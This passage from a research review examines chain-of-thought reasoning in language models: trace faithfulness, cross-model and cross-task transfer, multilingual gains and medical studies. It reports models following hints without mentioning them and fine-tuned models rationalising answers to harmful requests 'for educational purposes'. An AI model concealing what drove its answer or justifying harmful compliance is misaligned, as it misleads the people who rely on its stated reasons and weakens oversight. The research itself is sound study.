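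How well a trace teaches also depends on the student. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) distinguishes a trace's content (the facts and connections it expresses) from its accessibility to a particular student. A trace with familiar wording can contain a wrong step, and a valid derivation can be too hard for a given student to learn. The paper therefore proposes editing the supporting derivation and choosing among the versions based on how the student responds. This may well teach the student better, but each edit moves the text further from what the teacher wrote.

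### Why useful traces need not be faithful

Transfer experiments measure how a text affects its reader. Let P_R be the probability that receiver R gives the answer a. The benefit of trace z is then

$$\text{benefit}(z) = P_R(a \mid x, z) - P_R(a \mid x).$$

For a fixed trace, this expression does not depend on the provider. A provider that worked through the triangle problem and one that only recalled the answer would get the same score for the same six steps, and adding more receivers would not change that.

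No single model wrote the ensemble traces, so they cannot be an accurate record of how any one model reached its answer. They still produced more agreement than traces from a single model.

A trace can even pass on an influence that it doesn't mention, such as the professor's suggestion in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment. If a different model read one of those chains and chose the suggested option, the experimenter would record a successful transfer, even though the chain gave the receiver no indication that the suggestion had influenced the provider.

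Transfer can provide indirect evidence that a trace explains the provider's reasoning. If several different models fail without the trace but succeed with it, and the trace does not contain the answer, then it contains information that a language model can use. The provider is also a language model, so it could probably have used the same information. To find out whether it did, an experimenter has to change the steps and observe the provider, as in an intervention test, or examine its activations.

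Failed transfer is no easier to interpret. The trace may be incomplete because the provider relied on something it did not write down, or it may be faithful but too compressed for a weaker model to follow. Either could explain GPT-OSS-120B's low transfer scores, and Roytburg and colleagues did not test which is right. A transfer score, like the advantage of a step, depends on the model that reads the text.

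Faithfulness to the provider doesn't matter for some purposes. Pal and colleagues are interested partly in scientific discovery, where a researcher may want to learn about a disease or a theorem rather than about the model. A correct proof is equally valuable whether the model used its steps or added them afterwards. But the researcher does need to know that the argument is correct, and agreement among receivers can't establish this, because the same mistake in a trace can lead them all to the same wrong answer.

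## Do the gains carry over to other tasks and languages?

Cross-model transfer keeps the question fixed and changes the model, whereas Wei and colleagues originally hoped for a method that would help one model with almost any task that people can solve through language. Experiments on this claim have tested three different things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. The first is whether the same prompt helps with a new kind of task, such as a reading exercise instead of a sum. The second is whether a model that has been shown how to solve small problems can then solve larger ones. The third is whether training a model to reason about mathematics also makes it better at programming.

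### The same prompt on a different kind of task

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answers, in a total of 1,218 experiments.

| Type of task | Average gain from CoT, in points |
|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| All other types | 0.7 |

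They call a problem symbolic if it translates naturally into an accepted formal system, as 12 × 4 does. A question about where on a river someone could catch water in an upright cup does not. Even the 0.7-point gain on other tasks may overstate the benefit, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation.

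Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. CoT raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder problems, but made little or no difference on most tests of commonsense and reading. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or in the model's output. The sign is a marker of calculation, but users can't rely on it to decide in advance whether to ask for a chain, since it may appear only after the model starts calculating.

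In the categories of knowledge, commonsense and "soft reasoning", 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset still showed a statistically significant gain. StrategyQA accounted for ten of them, probably because its questions were designed to reward breaking them into parts. The threshold for significance was very strict, so some of the other 123 combinations may have had real but smaller gains.

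To find out why calculation benefits most, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney reports 48 people and Kelly says this is 20% too high. The plan is the equation 1.2n = 48, and executing it gives n = 40. They had models write such plans as programs or logical formulas, then solve them immediately, in written steps, or with outside software. For many models and datasets, a plan followed by an immediate answer produced less than half the gain. Solving the plan in written steps did much better, and using outside software usually did best. This fits the argument from layers, because a model mainly needs to write down intermediate results, and a commonsense question has few of them.

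The benefit of tree search also varies with the task. Chen and colleagues calculate that the Game of 24 allows 4! × 4³ = 1,536 combinations of numbers and operations, compared with 2³ = 8 combinations for a Knights and Knaves puzzle with three characters. They tested ToT's generator and evaluator separately. When an oracle evaluated the steps, ToT often did worse than CoT on Knights and Knaves unless the oracle was very accurate.

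### Reasoning models and the cost of extra steps

Reasoning models are trained to write a chain of thought whether or not the prompt includes "Let's think step by step." Some recent studies therefore compare the same model with its thinking mode on and off.

*SyntaxBench* (2026) makes this comparison on operations with single characters, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When the prompt contained one example, Qwen3.6-27B was more accurate without thinking than with it, and thinking clearly hurt on the palindrome task. Thinking made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B. These tasks are symbolic in Sprague and colleagues' sense, since a short program can do them, so the type of task alone doesn't predict a gain. The models already did most of them almost perfectly, so there was little for the written steps to improve, and writing them out could introduce mistakes.

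Results on commonsense questions are mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped when a model had to work out what a speaker meant, but hurt on some questions with a misleading phrase or physical assumption. On those questions, the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. In medicine, *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that a CoT prompt corrected 512 of MedGemma's 4,183 answers but made 750 correct answers wrong.

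The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy typically rises with the length of a trace, peaks and then falls. Wrong answers also tend to have longer traces than right ones. That correlation is weak evidence that length does harm, because a hard question can cause both. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides better evidence from theory-of-mind tasks, in which a model has to infer what other people believe. Limiting thinking tokens reduced the failures, so length itself apparently caused some of them. The models also tended to start from one of the offered answers and look for a justification. They chose wrong options less often when they had to reach a conclusion before comparing it with the options.

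### From small examples to larger problems

If worked examples teach a model a procedure, a model shown the procedure on three items should be able to apply it to ten. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this with Blocksworld, a planning task with toy blocks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the model has to build one specified stack, which only requires finding the bottom block and adding the others in order. The examples showed small stacks, and the test problems had up to 20 blocks.

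Some prompts showed more general methods than others. The plan-checking prompt stated the situation before each action and explained why the action was allowed, a method that works for any planning problem of this formal kind. The universal procedure, which puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks, works for any Blocksworld problem. The stacking procedure works only for problems that start with all the blocks on the table. The table gives accuracy on 261 problems that start this way.

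| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Question and "let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| General examples without reasoning | 13.7% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| Examples with plan checking | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Universal procedure | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Stacking procedure | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

The plan-checking chain cost Claude 3 Opus more than two thirds of its correct answers compared with plain examples.

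In Stechly and colleagues' results, the universal procedure did almost as well as the most specific prompt for the two OpenAI models and considerably better for Claude, although it applies to far more problems. This contradicts their claim that only the most specific prompt came near the full improvement. Their finding about stack size is stronger. Accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew, whichever prompt they used, while an ordinary planning program solves all of these problems.

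Stechly and colleagues found the same decline when they enlarged tasks from earlier CoT papers, except on one that asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of people have each flipped it or left it alone. On that task, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes with up to four people, the largest number in the original study, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until there were 31. When it had to join the last letters of many words, its accuracy fell to that of direct answers. Its output still contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. The researchers conclude that CoT had changed the style of the output without teaching the model the procedure.

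Falling accuracy on longer problems doesn't by itself prove that a model has failed to learn a general procedure. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time, even if it has learned the procedure perfectly. Stechly and colleagues tried to exclude this explanation for nested arithmetic such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)). They tested five models on all 118 single calculations that can occur, and every model got every one right, yet GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions. This rules out errors in the single calculations, but the model could still make mistakes in finding the innermost bracket or copying the rest of the expression, which are needed at each step of a long problem and weren't tested by the single calculations.

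*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) describes how models lost track of the blocks' positions while carrying out plans in Blocksworld. It also argues that the usual CoT examples suit planning badly because they are linear, while planning often requires backtracking.

### Unfamiliar problems in a controlled setting

Outsiders don't know exactly what a commercial model was trained on, so they can't easily tell whether a test problem is new to it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models from scratch on artificial puzzles. One operation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model must apply two operations in a row, and the trace shows the result of the first.

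The models got the whole chain right every time when tested on familiar pairs of operations, but only 0.01% of the time when they had trained on three of the four possible pairs and were tested on the fourth. For example, moving the letters of APPLE 13 places twice should give NCCYR and then APPLE again. A model that has never seen this pair may write NCCYR correctly but then apply the other operation, as it learned to do in training, which gives CCYRN. In this test, the models always got the intermediate step right but almost never the answer. When the researchers reversed the order of two different operations, the models wrote the intermediate step for the order they knew, but their answers were always right because the order doesn't affect the result.

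Other changes caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter words added or removed letters to make three- and five-letter words fit that length. Inserting a meaningless token into the question also lowered accuracy. But adding about 0.015% of unseen examples to further training was enough for a model to learn a new combination quickly. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of pattern matching, but it could also mean the model had nearly learned the general rule.

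They support their account with an upper limit on the error:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

R stands for the average error, B for the largest possible error on one question, n for the number of training examples, and δ for the probability that the limit fails. Δ measures how different the test questions are from the training questions, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The formula sets an upper limit on error but doesn't predict that errors will rise. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the limit is at least B, which no error can exceed anyway. Four-letter and five-letter words don't overlap, so Δ is 1 whether a model fails on the longer words or handles them perfectly.

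The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the puzzles and found similar trends, so the failures aren't limited to tiny models. But all of these models learned the task from a narrow set of examples. A frontier model was trained on text about ciphers, word games and much else, and may be able to combine what it learned in ways that a model trained on two operations cannot. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how much a test question differs from a commercial model's training data. This makes their account hard to refute for such models, because a defender can explain any success by assuming that the training data contained something similar.

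In one of the few direct replies, Sean Goedecke writes on his blog that he doesn't consider it a very good paper, and notes that the transformer it trains has only about 600,000 parameters. But size can't be the whole explanation, because some small models do generalise. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trained a transformer on examples that needed at most four steps, rewarding only correct answers, and the model then solved examples that needed up to 11. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on correct traces, and these also solved most problems somewhat longer than any in their training. These results suggest that the range of the training data and the training method matter at least as much as size.

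Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models' accuracy on puzzles collapsed above a certain level of complexity. The test itself can cause part of such a collapse, because a model that has to write out every move may reach its output limit. The same model might succeed if it could write and run a program instead.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

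Mathematics is a popular training subject because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that did well in mathematics and found that most had not improved in other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than those trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce traces that someone else has written.

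Because the models differed in many other ways, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One learned from traces generated by the larger Qwen3-32B, and the other received a reward for correct answers. Each figure below is the average of four tests.

| Tests | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
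| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0%.)

The last row, which includes conversation and following instructions, shows the clearest difference. After SFT, the score on HaluEval, a test of whether a model recognises made-up content, fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Such a steep fall may be due less to lost knowledge than to answers that no longer had the expected form.

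For other reasoning, the evidence is weaker than Huan and colleagues suggest. They measure transfer as the average relative gain in a group of tests, divided by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

They report 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for SFT, but their formula and printed scores give about 84 and 86, which puts SFT slightly ahead. One planning test, ACPBench, dominates both numbers because the original model scored only 10.7% on it and both methods raised this to over 65%. On the other three tests, the average relative gain was 26% for reinforcement learning and about zero for SFT.

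Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. On mathematics questions, supervised fine-tuning shifted the model's activations more than twice as far as reinforcement learning. On tasks with little reasoning, where the scores differed most, the shifts were nearly the same (38.2 and 36.9), so activation shift does not explain the difference well. Changes in the probabilities of individual words differed more clearly between the two methods.

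Other researchers have since found the same general pattern. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports it for a 4B model trained both ways on the same data. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning preserves other skills better, but that it brings only limited gains outside mathematics.

### Whether supervised training had enough time

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through 20,480 mathematics traces and reproduced the weak transfer from SFT. When they continued for eight passes, performance in other fields often fell at first, then recovered and rose above its starting level. The model's traces were longest when performance was worst and became shorter as it recovered. Someone who tested the model only early in training would have concluded that SFT damages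 other abilities.

Repetition mattered more than the number of updates to the model. After 640 updates, the model scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when trained on eight passes through 2,500 examples, and 46.8% when trained on one pass through the full training set.

The results also depended heavily on what the model studied. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

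| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, final summaries only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Mathematics, low-quality solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Number game, long traces | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The last row is the most surprising because the traces came from Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the Game of 24, yet training on them improved the model's programming and science. Countdown can't teach chemistry, so the model presumably learned habits such as checking a result and trying another approach, and applied them to knowledge it already had. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that training on traces mainly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do sometimes.

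InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger than Qwen3-14B but less capable, benefited much less from the same game. Its AIME score rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Safety worsened even where reasoning improved. Trained models sometimes produced reasoning that justified answering harmful requests, for example "for educational purposes". Safety worsened much more with long traces than without them.

Ren and colleagues show that SFT on mathematics can transfer. They did not set out to test whether reinforcement learning transfers better when both methods have enough training time, so that part of Huan and colleagues' claim remains open.

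Researchers also disagree about how much it matters which model wrote the traces. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced Qwen3-32B's traces with DeepSeek-R1's. But *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces generalised clearly worse than models trained on GPT-OSS-120B's, even with more training and a higher output limit. GPT-OSS-120B's traces had ranked eleventh of 12 when weak models only read them as prompts, so traces that are hard to use as prompts may still be good training material.

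### Shared methods and shared subjects

The most recent comparison casts doubt on a general rule about reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. The models come from different families, and only the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions, so it had more existing skills to lose.

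Cheng and colleagues suggest that training changes which approaches a model prefers. They asked Qwen 240 questions 16 times each, before and after training, and had a language model classify the approaches it used. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that the original model had not used on that question. Some of these may not have been new, because an approach that the original model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

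Their mathematical model of this process separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out. For a new question, let S be the strategies that training has favoured on similar questions, M the strategies that work, and p₀ the original model's probabilities. Under simplifying assumptions, the chance that the trained model picks a strategy that works is

$$p_{\text{RL}}(M) = \frac{p_0(S \cap M)}{p_0(S)}.$$

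Suppose the original model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only B and C work on the new question. It uses a working strategy half the time. If training limits it to B and C, this rises to 100%. If training limits it to A and B and keeps their relative odds the same, this falls to 30/80, or 37.5%. If only A remains, it falls to zero. The same training can therefore help with one task and harm another. Real networks don't satisfy the assumptions exactly, and Cheng and colleagues claim only that their results are compatible with the theory.

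A separate study supports the emphasis on strategies. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) trained five models on problems that shared either the solution method or the topic of the test problems. Training on problems with the same method worked better in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 points in one set of experiments and 14.3 in the other, even though problems on the same topic looked more alike.

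Training on other tasks can also improve mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7B model only on logic puzzles, first by SFT and then by reinforcement learning. The share of very hard mathematics problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. But mathematics may be unusually easy to improve. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a 4B model on one of four fields at a time and found that all four helped with mathematics, while logic and puzzles barely benefited from training on anything else. A study that measures transfer only by mathematics scores will therefore tend to overstate how general reasoning is.

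### Languages

Most of the experiments above used English. Sprague and colleagues deliberately restricted theirs to English, and Zhao and colleagues list transfer between languages among the changes they did not test. The claim that the method works in other languages appeared soon after the method did. Shi and colleagues called language models "multilingual chain-of-thought reasoners" in the title of a 2022 paper, which Stechly and colleagues cite.

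To test this claim, a researcher has to compare answers with and without a chain in each language:

$$\text{gain}_{\ell} = \text{accuracy}_{\ell}(\text{CoT}) - \text{accuracy}_{\ell}(\text{direct}).$$

A lower score in one language does not show that CoT fails there. Suppose CoT raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 80% in English and from 40% to 70% in Swahili. The model is still less accurate in Swahili, but CoT improves its accuracy more there.

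*BrainBench* compares scores between languages but doesn't measure this gain. On its commonsense questions, models scored 2.6 points lower on average in Chinese than in English, though Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6.0 points higher. The paper suggests that Chinese phrasing may disrupt shortcuts the model learned from English. Translation may also have made some trick questions easier, since an ambiguity in English doesn't always carry over to another language.

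Success with tree search at the Game of 24 is also poor evidence that a model can propose and score steps equally well in different languages, because the game consists almost entirely of numbers.

A reasoning model's trace can be in a different language from the question, as when DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixes English and Chinese. A mixed trace may improve the answer but be of little use as an explanation to a reader who knows only one of the two languages.

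## What has been found in medicine, law and other applied fields?

Doctors and judges have to give reasons for their decisions, so a model that writes out its reasoning appeals to them as an assistant. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, for example, credits DeepSeek-R1's chains with "a degree of interpretability that is crucial for medical applications". Researchers can look for evidence for such a claim by measuring whether the model's answers are accurate, whether experts approve of its rationales, whether users catch more of its errors when they read the rationales, and whether the rationales are faithful. Applied researchers usually measure accuracy, sometimes add experts' ratings, and infer the rest.

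### How often papers rely on the chain

Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent CoT preprints from the end of April 2024 to early June 2025 to estimate how common the interpretability claim is. Each had at least eight pages and mentioned "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in its abstract. GPT-4o assigned each paper the highest level that applied, out of five.

| Level | Role of the chain of thought in the paper | Share of papers |
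|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | No interpretability claim, or one that serves only as framing | 63.1% |
| 2 | The paper shows the chain to people as an explanation, but no method or argument depends on it | 15.2% |
| 3 | A method depends on the chain being an account of the model's computation | 18.6% |
| 4 | A safety or deployment argument depends on it | 3.1% |

GPT-4o received only each paper's abstract, parts of its introduction and conclusion, any section on limitations, and the passages around words such as "interpretability", up to 12,000 characters in all. It was prompted to identify which of the paper's claims would become false if chains of thought were proven not to reflect a model's computation.

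The combined figure for levels 3 and 4, 21.7%, is probably too high. Barez and colleagues classified 100 random papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two classifications were within one level of each other for 80% of the papers. The human reader gave a lower level to ten papers that GPT-4o had put at level 3 or 4, and put nine of those ten at level 0. GPT-4o should put about 22 of 100 random papers at the top two levels, so the human reader apparently disagreed with nearly half of those placements. The prompt makes some disagreement likely because it gives filtering training data by "reasoning quality" as an example of level 3, but a student model can learn from a trace whether or not the trace is faithful to the teacher.

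The top two levels accounted for 14 of 35 medical papers (40%), 14 of 37 on autonomous systems (38%) and 3 of 13 on law and finance (23%). The researchers added further automatic and manual checks for these fields, but the groups are small. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are 26–56% for medicine, 24–54% for autonomous systems and 8–50% for law and finance. The claim therefore seems to be more common in medicine and autonomous systems than among CoT papers in general. The law and finance group is too small for a comparison, since one paper more or less would change its share by eight percentage points.

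Barez and colleagues also looked at 276 papers whose main goal was interpretability. Only 20 used CoT as the means of interpretation, while 81 used it as one component of a method and 165 did not use it. Interpretability researchers evidently seldom rely on CoT alone.

### Prompts modelled on medical training

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 imitate the reasoning methods doctors learn. They took diagnostic questions from the US medical licensing exam, removed the answer options, and wrote five prompts with two worked examples each. In one example, an 80-year-old woman suddenly becomes short of breath after a hip operation and has petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, on her chest. The ordinary CoT prompt contains step-by-step reasoning from these findings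 to a diagnosis of fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow blocks blood vessels. The differential-diagnosis prompt lists six possible causes, then uses the petechiae to choose between them. In the Bayesian prompt, the probability of fat embolism starts at 0.05% and rises with each finding to 60%.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CoT | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive (matching symptoms to diseases) | 48% | 77% |
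| Analytic (reasoning from physiology) | 40% | 78% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
| Bayesian | 42% | 72% |

None of GPT-4's other scores differed significantly from its score with ordinary CoT. Savage and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have reached its answers first and then explained them in whatever format the prompt asked for. Alternatively, the strategies that help doctors may not help GPT-4, or the questions may not have contained enough information for a higher score. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

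A mistake in one of the handwritten examples shows how easily the format can hide a gap in reasoning. The Bayesian prompt tracks the rising probability that a second patient has Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart after a heart attack. The last figure, 55%, is instead the probability of a heart attack, but the conclusion is still Dressler syndrome.

Savage and colleagues base their case for interpretability on 100 of GPT-4's rationales. They found false logical statements in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right ones. If GPT-4 is right 78% of the time, then

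$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{logical error}) = \frac{0.65 \times 0.22}{0.65 \times 0.22 + 0.18 \times 0.78} \approx 0.50.$$

A physician who finds a logical error in the rationale should therefore raise the estimated chance of a wrong diagnosis from 22% to about 50%, and one who finds none should lower it to about 11%. This is useful even if the rationale isn't faithful. The researchers inferred that physicians could use rationales this way, but nobody in the study tried to catch GPT-4's mistakes with them. About a third of the wrong answers had no logical error in their rationales.

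### A chain with a decision rule

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis*, trained a model to follow a fixed diagnostic procedure. Their DiagnosisGPT, which has 34 billion parameters, summarises the patient's symptoms and retrieves a few candidates from a database of 9,604 diseases. It then writes an analysis of the candidates and gives each one a confidence c, with all the confidences adding up to 1. A threshold τ determines what happens next:

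$$\text{next action} = \begin{cases} \text{diagnose the most likely disease} & \text{if } c_{\max} > \tau, \\ \text{ask about another symptom} & \text{if } c_{\max} \le \tau. \end{cases}$$

In one case the highest confidence was 0.45, which was below the threshold, so the model asked about another symptom. The patient's reply raised the confidence enough for the model to make a diagnosis, which was correct.

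Chen and colleagues tested the system on 1,148 real cases with three candidate diseases each. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, it asked 3.1 questions per case and got 64.5% right, while GPT-4 asked 0.6 questions per case and got 62.5% right. When neither could ask questions, GPT-4 was more accurate, at 60.1% to the system's 56.9%. The system's small lead therefore depends on the extra questions the threshold makes it ask. A version trained to decide without the confidence step asked fewer questions and was less accurate.

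Like the log of a tree search, the threshold makes one part of the decision transparent, namely why the system asked a question instead of giving a diagnosis. The confidence scores were also informative. When the model was given all the symptoms and answered only if its confidence exceeded 0.55, it was right more than 90% of the time on all three datasets.

It is less clear how DiagnosisGPT arrives at its confidence in each disease. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the confidence depends on the symptoms, the candidate diseases and the written analysis, so the model could derive it from the symptoms without using the analysis. The main experiments do not test this by changing the analysis and checking whether the confidence changes. The training data give reason to doubt that the model relies on the analysis, because some of the analyses it learned from were adjusted to reach a known answer.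 GPT-4 wrote the chains for invented patients whose disease the researchers already knew, and if a chain gave too much confidence to another disease, the researchers had the reasoning revised until the numbers fitted.

GPT-4 rated 2,000 of the chains and people rated 100. In both sets of ratings, the new chains covered the patient's symptoms and the candidate diseases more completely than ordinary CoT. A chain can cover all of these and still leave out what determined the model's answer. Chen and colleagues present the chain as support for physicians' decisions but did not have physicians make decisions with it.

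### Radiologists who read the reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested what physicians do with a rationale. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a language model. The other groups received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or as a chain of thought.

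| Form of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases in which it was not.)

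Only the chain of thought produced a gain clearly different from zero. This gain was 7.2 points larger than the gain from the diagnosis alone, although the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures support this conclusion only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with a chain of thought as with a diagnosis alone, so the chain did not help them catch more errors. Part of its advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it wrote a chain, which could account for several of the 7.2 points. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the chain, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone,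 and the chain had no significant effect. A regression that controlled for the correctness of the advice still showed an advantage for the chain, so the evidence that reading it helps is mixed.

The radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to errors in GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations. They agreed with its correct diagnoses in 90.8% of assessments when the explanation was right and in 94.0% when it was wrong. This did no harm, because the diagnoses were correct, and some radiologists may have recognised the disease themselves. But the similar rates suggest that they didn't always check the explanation before accepting the diagnosis.

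*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews earlier studies that also give reasons for caution. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a model's diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not prevent this.

Automatic reviewers may also be unreliable. For *CLExEval* (2026), physicians made 5,600 annotations of 200 reasoning traces about rare diseases. Some explanations of wrong diagnoses were fluent and well organised enough to seem clinically convincing. The researchers then had language models review 142 outputs that people had confirmed were wrong. GPT-4o-mini approved 47.9% of them, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, approved every one for which it returned a valid score.

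### What medical models rely on

Direct tests of faithfulness in medicine are recent. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 licensing-exam questions. For each question, the model wrote up to five reasoning steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quoted passage at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again. The answer changed after only about 10% of these replacements.

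*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls this method the closest existing way to measure faithfulness in clinical reasoning, and describes it as redacting the reasoning steps. However, the redactions were made to the question, not to the written reasoning. Exam questions usually contain several findings that point to the same disease. The woman in the earlier example has petechiae, confusion, breathing difficulty and a recent hip operation, so a model might well use the petechiae when they are mentioned and still diagnose a fat embolism when they are removed.

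Accuracy fell slightly for all three models after the removals, although Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. Their comparison is misleading because they subtract the rate at which wrong answers became right from the rate at which right answers became wrong, and the models had given far more right answers. ChatGPT started with 92 right and 8 wrong. If 5% of its right answers became wrong and 33% of its wrong answers became right, the difference would be the reported −28 points, but accuracy would fall by about 2 points. Their hint test gives clearer evidence, since the models usually followed wrong hints and two of them almost never mentioned it.

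In a separate part of the study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 medical questions from an internet forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. With ChatGPT, the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The physicians rated qualities such as logical consistency, medical accuracy and potential harm, which can be judged without knowing how the model reached its answer, although the abstract describes these ratings as assessments of faithfulness.

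*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) does alter the written chain in one test. Across 14 models and four medical benchmarks, corrupting it left median accuracy almost unchanged, and CoT prompts did no better than prompts for a direct answer. This fits the earlier results on knowledge questions, which models can often answer without written steps.

The same researchers also edited the questions in clinically meaningful ways. After 72.9% of the edits, the chain of thought did not take up the new evidence and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians judged that the original correct answer was still defensible in 98.5% of those cases, so keeping it was usually reasonable. The more serious problem is that the chain didn't discuss the changed evidence, which a doctor would expect to read about. The rate of such cases ranged from 26% for Meditron-7B to as much as 96% for other models.

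The table shows which of the four outcomes each medical study measured.

| Study | Accuracy | Experts' view of rationales | Users catching errors | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage and colleagues | Measured | Errors counted in 100 rationales | Inferred | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Measured | Coverage rated, mostly by GPT-4 | Inferred | Inferred |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Measured | Explanations marked right or wrong | Measured | Not tested |
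| *CLExEval* | Measured | Measured | Tested with models as reviewers | Not tested |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Measured | Answers to patients' questions rated | Not tested | Partly tested |
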